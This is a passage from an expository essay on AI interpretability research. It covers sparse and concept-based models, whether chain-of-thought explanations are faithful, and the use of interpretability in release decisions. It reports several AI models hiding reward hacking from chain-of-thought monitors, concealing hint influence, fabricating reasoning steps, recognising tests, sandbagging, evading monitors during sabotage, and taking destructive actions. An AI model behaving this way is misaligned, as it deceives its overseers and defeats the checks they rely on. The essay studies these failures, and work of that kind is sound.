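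But LayerNorm had partly undone the effect of SoLU, the change meant to make the models readable. The lists (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) look very different to a person inspecting a layer, but LayerNorm turns both into (1, −1, 1, −1). Later layers can therefore use a feature that SoLU has shrunk almost to nothing. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the models had two tiers of features, one that people could see in single neurons and another that was harder to find than in an ordinary model. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After LayerNorm, many more of the weak activations had nothing to do with either word. This fits the suspicion, though the check was informal because he knew which examples were which.

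The test of interpretability was also limited, because the evaluators looked only at strong activations before LayerNorm. A neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things otherwise. In a note added later, the researchers say they became more pessimistic about this measure, particularly once designers start optimising for strong activations to have a single meaning. Part of the gain from 35% to 60% was therefore only in how interpretable the neurons looked. The following year Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave up trying to train models without superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders.

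### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Because each neuron has few connections, training cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons.

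They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the model at its average activation. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code.

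The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model produces the matching mark. The model can still do the task if the researchers remove everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapses if they delete only the circuit. The account of this circuit is complete, unlike that of the indirect-object circuit.

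Another circuit allowed Gao and colleagues to predict errors. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and it ends a list with two closing brackets instead of one if the average exceeds a threshold. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list is 40 tokens long, the average is 0.05 and the model closes only one. The real model did fail on long nested lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also make it add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment beforehand. These were good predictions from the model's internals, although nobody checked whether people testing only its behaviour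 would have found the same errors as quickly.

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, which took about a day for each. They only partially explained how a model keeps track of a variable's type. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of ordinary models.

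A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of equal ability. Larger models improve the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect anyone to train a leading commercial model this way. Their paper also does not cite ARCHES.

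They suggest using sparse models to study ordinary ones instead. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with small "bridges" that translate each one's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, which tested whether a line of code should end with a colon. A developer might one day train such a sparse model for a narrow subject like deception, but this would again be a way to analyse a finished model.

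### Concepts built into a larger model

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they built a layer of named concepts into it. They compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used a trained annotator to label more than a trillion tokens. The model has to pass its internal state through the concept layer just before it chooses a token. The score for a possible token *y* is

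*ℓ*(*y*) = Σ*_c* *φ_c*(*y*) + *ρ*(*y*)

where *φ_c*(*y*) is the contribution of concept *c* and *ρ*(*y*) is a remainder that no named concept accounts for. For example, if the score for "goal" is 5, football might contribute 3, news reporting 1 and the remainder 1. Removing the football concept at this point lowers the score to exactly 2, because the parts simply add up.

Steerling was also trained to fill in hidden tokens, so researchers can hide a word in the prompt and measure how the output changes. This test is a better guide to how much the word mattered in Steerling than in an ordinary model, which may behave strangely merely because its training never included hidden tokens.

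Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer imposed a small penalty that stayed constant across a thousandfold range of computation. If this holds for much larger models, it is the best evidence yet for strong tractability, at least for the limited kind of interpretability the model offers. These are the developer's own results. In a partial check by other researchers, *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) reports that suppressing a group of concepts in Steerling brought the probability of the associated words close to zero, and that adding the group raised it. The paper also notes that Steerling's design guarantees only some of the desired properties, and that others depend on the training objective.

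Steerling's explanations cover much less than those of a weight-sparse circuit. They show how concepts combine to produce a token, but a large and otherwise ordinary transformer determines which concepts are active. An explanation that football contributed 3 points does not show why the football concept was active. The labels can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues describe a hypothetical "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The contributions would still add up correctly, but a person reading the label would miss the gender information that affected the answer. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

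They also report that interpretability improves as the models grow, meaning that larger models predict concepts more accurately, separate known from unknown concepts better, route more of each prediction through named concepts, and represent concepts in ways that match their labels more closely. None of these measures shows that people predict the model's behaviour better or catch more of its mistakes.

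These experiments have therefore partly achieved the aim of training models to be explainable. Weight-sparse models are easier to understand in detail, but they are small and need an extremely large amount of compute for what they can do. Steerling is much larger and needs less compute for what it can do, but its developers have made only part of its computation readable.

### When the explanation becomes the target

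Some of these methods constrain a network's structure. Others reward a model for how its explanation looks to a person or program, which is riskier. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a coding test by cheating, averages 0.4 for trying honestly, and loses 0.8 if a monitor detects a plan to cheat. Cheating openly then earns 0.2, less than trying honestly. But if the model can cheat without revealing its plan, it keeps the full point, so training against the monitor favours hidden cheating most.

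In 2025 researchers at OpenAI found roughly this pattern in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They were training a reasoning model on programming tasks and had another language model monitor its reasoning for cheating. This worked well at first because the model often wrote that it intended to cheat. When they also penalised such thoughts during training, some of the cheating stopped. With enough of this pressure, though, the model kept cheating without writing down its intention, so the monitor missed it. The researchers advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even if that means tolerating some unpleasant reasoning.

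ARCHES warned against rewarding convincing explanations, whereas OpenAI's researchers penalized alarming ones, and their model hid a plan rather than an error. In both cases, though, the score depends on how a reader reacts to the explanation, so a model can improve its score without making the explanation more accurate. The experiment also used one language model to score another's reasoning, which is a modern version of the automatic feedback that Critch and Krueger suggested, and it shows how such feedback can go wrong.

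The result concerns written reasoning, which OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes as useful for monitoring now but brittle if people rely on it completely. It does not settle whether training against a probe or a sparse autoencoder feature would do similar damage. It might, because a model could in principle represent deceit along a direction that the probe does not measure. That would be a problem for the third use of interpretability that Krueger listed in his reply to Wentworth, training against a measure of deception, because success would make the measure less trustworthy.

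Structural constraints are safer in this respect because whether a weight is zero does not depend on a reader's judgement. But they can still fail. Nobody rewarded the SoLU models for appearing interpretable, yet they learned to carry hidden features through LayerNorm because doing so improved their predictions. Gao and colleagues reduced the risk of fooling themselves by constraining the number of nonzero weights during training but judging the models by the size of their circuits, which training had not optimised directly.

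Critch and Krueger recommended something similar for formal safety checks. They argued that when the stakes are very high, developers should always withhold some criteria from the design process and use them only to decide whether to deploy. This implies that a developer who trains against one deception detector should keep another in reserve. But even a reserved detector loses some of its value if the developer keeps retraining the model until it passes and then releases it.

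## Whether explanations are faithful and help people judge

Keeping a model's written reasoning out of the training objective, as OpenAI's researchers advised, does not tell a developer whether that reasoning was accurate to begin with. Critch and Krueger wanted explanations to match the process behind each decision, and they also wanted to know which explanations improve people's judgement. Meeting one aim does not guarantee the other. For example, a full log of a network's activations is perfectly accurate, but nobody can use it.

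The word "faithful" has more than one meaning in this field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps match as well, so that

*sᵢ* ≈ *xᵢ*

at every layer *i*, where *sᵢ* is the explanation's intermediate result and *xᵢ* is the model's. Suppose that a network doubles a number and then adds 6, which turns 4 into 8 and then 14. An explanation that adds 3 and then doubles also arrives at 14, but by way of 7. It will give the right output for every input while being wrong about how the network works. The 87% score for the indirect-object circuit was behavioural in this sense, whereas ARCHES asked for the stricter kind.

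An explanation written in English has no intermediate activations to compare with the model's, so researchers have to establish some fact about the model independently and check whether the explanation agrees with it.

### Hints in the question

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model admits using it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights, first without a hint and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Young adapted this design from Chen and colleagues. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the hint. The table covers the five kinds of hint that added text to the question.

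| Content of the hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
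| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young relied mainly on Claude's judgements. By that measure, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of influenced answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with a model's size. Someone monitoring these models by reading their written reasoning would have missed the hint's influence about three times in ten.

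The two scoring methods differ most on the professor's opinion. If a model mentions that opinion and then gives a long chemical argument for the same answer, the keyword search counts the mention as an acknowledgement, but Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The professor's opinion is among the influences that models are least likely to acknowledge by Claude's scores, but the one they acknowledge most by the keyword search. Young's conclusion that models conceal social pressure more than rule-breaking therefore depends on the scoring method.

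The experiment may also exaggerate unfaithfulness. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and on some questions a model may have been almost equally likely to give either of two answers. Any added sentence might then have changed its answer to the hinted one, and reasoning that didn't mention the hint's content would have been faithful. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would show how often this happens. On the other hand, Young's hints were unusually explicit, which he says may have made models more likely to acknowledge them.

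Users often see only the final answer. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. He interprets the gap as suppression, but short final answers would produce a similar gap. Whatever the cause, developers who can read the reasoning have a much better explanation than customers who can't.

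Acknowledging a hint is also a very low standard for faithfulness, because a chain of thought can mention the hint and still be wrong about everything else that affected the answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to logically contradictory questions but justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" This suggests that the answer came before the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

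### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Contradictions can expose a false explanation, but they do not show what the model did instead. To find that out, researchers need to look at the model's computation. In the best-known example, they used an attribution graph to examine how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

One pathway in the graph uses a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, giving a last digit of 5 for 6 + 9. The other pathway estimates the total at about 92. Together they favour 95 as the answer.

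The researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9. This method, which children learn at school, does give 95, but the graph contains no such procedure. The researchers also made a graph for the conversational version of the question, in which Claude gave the answer and then explained it, and found the same features. Claude had therefore not simply switched to the school method.

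Claude's explanation is partly right, since Claude does combine the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit. The rest seems to be what Critch and Krueger called a rationalization. Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately adjusted its weights until they produced correct sums, and nothing forced its explanations to match its calculations. Someone who relied on the explanation to predict mistakes would expect Claude to forget a carry now and then and answer 85. The graph instead suggests that the last digit and the approximate size could go wrong independently.

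An attribution graph captures only part of a model's computation, so it could in principle miss a carrying mechanism, although the suppression experiments mostly supported the two-pathway account.

Similar graphs have distinguished true steps from false ones in Claude's chain of thought. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it using the square root of 64, consistent with what it wrote. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it did not have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the user said that the final answer, five times the cosine, seemed to be 4, Claude wrote 0.8 for the cosine, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards by dividing 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Claude away from 0.8.

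A reader could not reliably have distinguished these cases from the text alone, because a made-up step can look just like a calculated one. Researchers have used mechanistic interpretability to check an explanation against the process it is supposed to describe, as ARCHES called for, but only for a few short problems that they selected.

### Asking a model what it notices

If models could report accurately on their own internal states, people would need fewer graphs. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by planting a known state. For each of 50 randomly selected words, he recorded a model's activations *a*(*w*) just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word *w*. He then subtracted the average for other words:

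*v_w* = *a*(*w*) − mean[*a*(*w*′)]

The result is a direction that represents the word. Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and steered it with this direction while it answered.

To succeed, a model had to report an injected thought and identify it correctly in a coherent response. The report had to come before the model wrote the injected word. Otherwise the model might have inferred the injection from its own text, much as an outside reader could infer from a passage about oceans that someone had injected "ocean".

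Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, which makes a false-alarm rate above 3% unlikely. So under these conditions, a positive report from Opus 4.1 was good evidence that something had been injected, but a denial was only weak evidence that nothing had. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model said that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed" while denying that it had detected anything.

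Lindsey ruled out two simple explanations for the successes. Injecting a word did not simply make the model more likely to answer "yes", because the same injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no". The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention the injected word, so Lindsey let it name any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

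A model's ability to notice injected thoughts is much less useful to an auditor who doesn't know what to ask. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection. Reliability also depended on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text. Some variants trained to avoid refusals often claimed to detect thoughts when none had been injected. Models with only the initial training reported injected thoughts no more often than they raised false alarms.

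Even when Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought, Lindsey could verify only that it had detected an injection and named the concept. The model also described some injected thoughts as intense or intrusive, but he thinks such details may be embellishment.

Another of his experiments shows that an explanation can depend on the model's internal state and still be false. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's side of a conversation and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude claimed to have intended it. Claude had apparently based its answer on those earlier activations, which Lindsey had altered.

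### Putting activations into words

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) did this in *Activation Oracles*, training models to answer questions, classify and predict nearby text, then testing them on tasks quite unlike their training. More varied training data consistently improved the results.

One test used a model that plays Taboo, a game in which it has to get the user to guess a secret word without writing it. When the researchers gave this model's activations to the oracle, the oracle identified both the secret word, "tree", and the model's goal. The researchers could check the answer because they knew which word the model had been trained to hide.

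An oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and then answer the question from that text, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion. If the model playing Taboo has just written about bark and leaves, an oracle that recovers those clues can correctly guess "tree" without finding any representation of the secret, so its answer would not be evidence of what the model was hiding. A fair test would give the same passage to a language model that cannot see the activations and credit the oracle only with what it adds to that model's answer.

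*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends improving the conversational training data and using activations from several layers and positions at once. It also suggests that the largest gains will come from improving the task in which the oracle learns from unlabelled text.

Natural language autoencoders have a built-in check, because a second model must rebuild the activations from the written description. A description with no information about the activations should fail, but one that mostly paraphrases the prompt could do fairly well, since the activations depend heavily on the prompt. Passing the check can therefore show that a description is informative, but not that it explains the model's decision.

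A description explains a decision only if it also identifies the cause. In *Would this change your answer?*, natural language autoencoders almost never identified the causes of the natural errors.

### Concepts a model is ready to express

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a different way to put activations into words. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, draws on a theory that information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate thought once it enters a shared "workspace". Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), illustrates this with the difference between planning a shopping trip and adjusting one's posture. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

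Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by asking how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts:

*Jₗ* = mean[∂*h*_final / ∂*hₗ*]

They then convert the activations at layer *l* into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

scores = softmax(*W_U* norm(*Jₗhₗ*))

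*W_U* is the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, and norm is a rescaling step. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to write at some point. Averaging across prompts matters because the effect in a single prompt would mix the concept with how that prompt uses it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens's readouts by editing the activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers "8". The lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activations unchanged, Claude answered "6". Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

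The spider direction might already have partly encoded the number 8, in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. But swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the numbers, as it should if the model identifies the animal first and then recalls how many legs it has.

Representations that the lens can read influence a model's reports far more than their size would suggest. The researchers asked Claude to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the direction for each concept into a part the lens could read and a remainder. The readable part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variation. When they swapped that part, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder, adjusted to the same strength.

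These experiments are a much better test of faithfulness than asking whether a description sounds plausible. They also show how a readout can mislead. In one experiment, Claude read passages in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" whatever the task. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still wrote in fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The readout identified a cause of the first response but not of the second.

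The lens can also miss information that Claude uses. When Claude continues a text with lines of fixed width, it has to keep track of each line's length, but the lens shows numbers only when a question requires a count. It would be wrong to conclude from their absence that Claude was not counting, just as it would be wrong to read "Spanish" as a cause of the fluent continuation.

The lens also misses concepts that do not correspond to a single token, and its readouts from the first third of the model are mostly noise. At any layer, the representations it can read account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. It did produce useful clues in one auditing test, showing the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models.

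Some of the results concern Claude's self-reports. In one version of the injected-thought test, the researchers injected nothing but began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. The most likely next word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while Claude was processing the question. The claim of an injection was false, but the word came from something in the activations. In another experiment, suppressing the most active readable representations made Claude's accounts of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, and had a similar effect on its accounts of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. Vivid language about experience seems to depend on these representations whether Claude is describing itself or someone else, so it is weak evidence that a model is examining itself.

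Suppressing the same representations reduced Claude's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the text held intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If so, Claude used the written steps to reach its answers. This is somewhat encouraging for people who rely on written reasoning, though it does not guarantee that every step was accurate.

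On this evidence, researchers have partly met the aim of faithful explanation. They have confirmed some explanations by intervening on the model and found others to be false. But a person who has only the explanation usually cannot tell whether it is true.

### Why language models do the marking

Many of these results depend on a language model's judgement. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the responses in Lindsey's main comparisons and the chains of thought in Young's study. Language models also write and test most descriptions of sparse autoencoder features.

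Scale is an obvious reason. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. Elhage and colleagues' evaluators spent at least about a minute on each neuron. At one minute per feature, a person would need 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work, to review them all. Researchers would also have to start again whenever they trained a new dictionary. By contrast, Young paid $48.99 to have Claude judge 10,276 chains of thought, or about half a cent each.

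Young compared automatic methods of judging acknowledgement with one another but did not check a sample by hand. In a companion study of the same cases, he found that the overall acknowledgement rate varied by 12.9 percentage points across three methods. For the professor's hint, agreement between two of them was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement this large means that at least one method was often wrong or was measuring something else. Even close agreement would not have proved the methods right, since language models can share a mistake.

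Scores for feature descriptions have another weakness besides the one Heap and colleagues found with random networks. A high score shows that a language model can use the description, but not that a person would understand it, apply it correctly to an unfamiliar case, or notice when it was wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard a good explanation as a kind of compression because it captures many observations concisely, but they point out that a compressed computer file does not help anybody understand its contents. They argue that mechanistic interpretability rests on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. A language model's success in using an explanation cannot confirm this conjecture, because the conjecture is about what people can understand.

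### What an experiment with people has to measure

ARCHES asked for explanations that improve judgement, so the natural test is to have people make decisions with and without them. How the experimenters count the results matters. In a hypothetical test, people review 100 answers from a model, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
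|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| With persuasive explanations | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82 |

Overall accuracy is the same in both rows, but the people in the second accept twice as many wrong answers and would probably feel more confident. If the wrong answers are the dangerous ones, the explanations have made the decisions worse. Critch and Krueger had this harm in mind when they warned against explanations that convince people without informing them. Experimenters can detect it only if they include enough of the model's mistakes and report the results for those separately.

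Testing whether explanations help people judge requires many decisions. If people are right 60% of the time without explanations and 70% with them, researchers need about 350 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A language model can make that many judgements in minutes, whereas a skilled auditor may need hours for each one.

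Of the work described so far, the audits of flawed models come closest to such an experiment, because people had to reach a verdict and the organisers knew the correct answer. But the audits involved too few people to measure how much an explanation helped.

They do give some idea of what people find difficult. The team looking for sandbagging could not tell when to trust its probes, which suggests that an explanation that is usually right may not improve a decision unless people also know when it is likely to be wrong. The auditor looking for sabotage had to go back to the conversations because the agent's summaries, though easier to read, left out evidence he needed.

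## Internal evidence in decisions to release models

ARCHES asked developers to know, before release, that a system is not both misaligned and prepotent. Large AI companies usually release each new model with a system card, a document that describes their tests and conclusions. Cards published since 2025 show how evidence from inside a model has contributed to release decisions.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

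Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, was the company's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability. These tests addressed a weakness in the behavioural tests. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, and models that write this rarely go on to do anything harmful. The newsletter Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* puts the rate at about 13%, much higher than for earlier models, and it was far higher on some tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its good results are a poor guide to how it will treat users. Excluding the responses that mention a test solves the problem only if the model mentions every test it recognises.

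Anthropic's researchers therefore looked in the model's activations for signs that it recognized tests. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared a snapshot saved partway through the model's later training with the final version. On tests for misalignment, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity had risen most. One responds to false statements and made-up terms, and another to machine-generated text. On one set of tests, the researchers measured activity only while the model read the prompt, so those results could not reflect the model's own written remarks about being tested.

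They also exaggerated the difference between the two versions. If *ℓ*_new and *ℓ*_old are the scores that the newer and older versions give to each possible token, the researchers sampled from

*ℓ* = *ℓ*_new + *α*(*ℓ*_new − *ℓ*_old)

With *α* at 1, a token whose score has risen from 2 to 3 gets a score of 4. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier in its responses, which suggests that the ordinary model sometimes came close to mentioning a test but did not.

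The researchers tested whether recognition affected behaviour by steering the model away from 14 directions associated with recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and another that introduced a real one. The tests used scenarios meant to elicit misbehaviour, such as a model deleting evidence against itself.

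| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, recognition suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

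Suppressing ten random features equally strongly produced no misaligned actions on the first test, so the misbehaviour probably did not result merely from disturbing the model. The second test is much weaker evidence because the increase was only one or a few responses in 50. In one transcript, the altered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

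Without steering, the features predicted behaviour poorly. The researchers took 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four of the features separated misaligned responses from aligned ones only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests seems to have played some part in the model's good behaviour, but most of the variation had other causes.

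Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 improved on earlier models partly because it recognised when it was being tested. This internal evidence gave the company reason, before release, to be less reassured by the model's zero misaligned actions in 100 prompts. The researchers also found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed most, but warned that this could not rule out deception.

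Anthropic based its decision to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 on other evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy matches safeguards to risks and depends heavily on a model's capabilities. Anthropic ran automated tests of Sonnet 4.5's abilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and AI research, found them below the level requiring stricter protection, and released the model with the same protections as Claude Opus 4.1. The company's account of the decision does not mention interpretability. In ARCHES's terms, Anthropic argued mainly from the model's limited power, whereas evidence about a model's internals bears mainly on misalignment.

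### From special investigation to routine

Anthropic used similar methods for Claude Opus 4.5, including an interpretability follow-up on deception by omission. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5 had, but internal and external analysis indicated that the newer model could often distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. The fall in mentions therefore did not show that the behavioural tests had become more trustworthy. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the finding and agrees with Anthropic that this unspoken recognition was not yet distorting the results much. It predicts that later models will become better at recognising tests while mentioning them less.

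With Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic extended the method from comparing snapshots to monitoring training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the techniques, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with features including ones labelled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Section 4b*, a companion summary of the alignment tests, describes an automated system that periodically sampled transcripts from late in training and used features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is marked).

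This comes close to the internal records that Critch and Krueger hoped for. The main difference is that a reviewer who reads a flagged transcript learns what the model has already done. Catching a harmful pattern during training is still useful because developers can act on it before they release the model.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release, though its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this. The decision is not known to have been based on anything the researchers saw in the model's activations. Nine days after the Mythos Preview card, the card for Claude Opus 4.7 presented the monitoring as an established procedure.

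Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.8 to be very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify. Reading a chain of thought misses any reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and the tests may underestimate how often the model recognises that it is being tested. Many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may only reflect shared assumptions.

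Internal evidence was more informative about the next model, Claude Mythos 5. In behavioural tests, it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A model that doesn't register that an action is forbidden may need clearer rules, but one that registers this and acts anyway probably needs different training. However, behavioural tests first found the problem, and Anthropic also relied on them to rank Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview.

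By the time of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour were modest so far, but the company called the trend worth watching. Across these cards, researchers used interpretability mainly to judge how far they could trust other tests. It repeatedly gave them reasons for caution, but it did not clearly reverse any decision to release a model.

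### OpenAI reads the reasoning instead

OpenAI has relied more on reading what its models write before they answer. In mid-2025, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Consistent with that description, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

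Monitorability here means how much incriminating information a model's chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the company measured it under ordinary conditions and in adversarial tests that gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports a "substantial decrease", with Astra scoring lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

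In the adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and suggested that the danger might therefore be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. It also noted that Astra had evaded monitors mostly when told to. These qualifications are fair, but they concern how Astra tends to behave, and a developer who has to rule out concealment also needs to know what the model can do, which is what the adversarial tests examined.

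Astra's design may be part of the explanation. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends activations through the same layers more than once, so it can do more of its work before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

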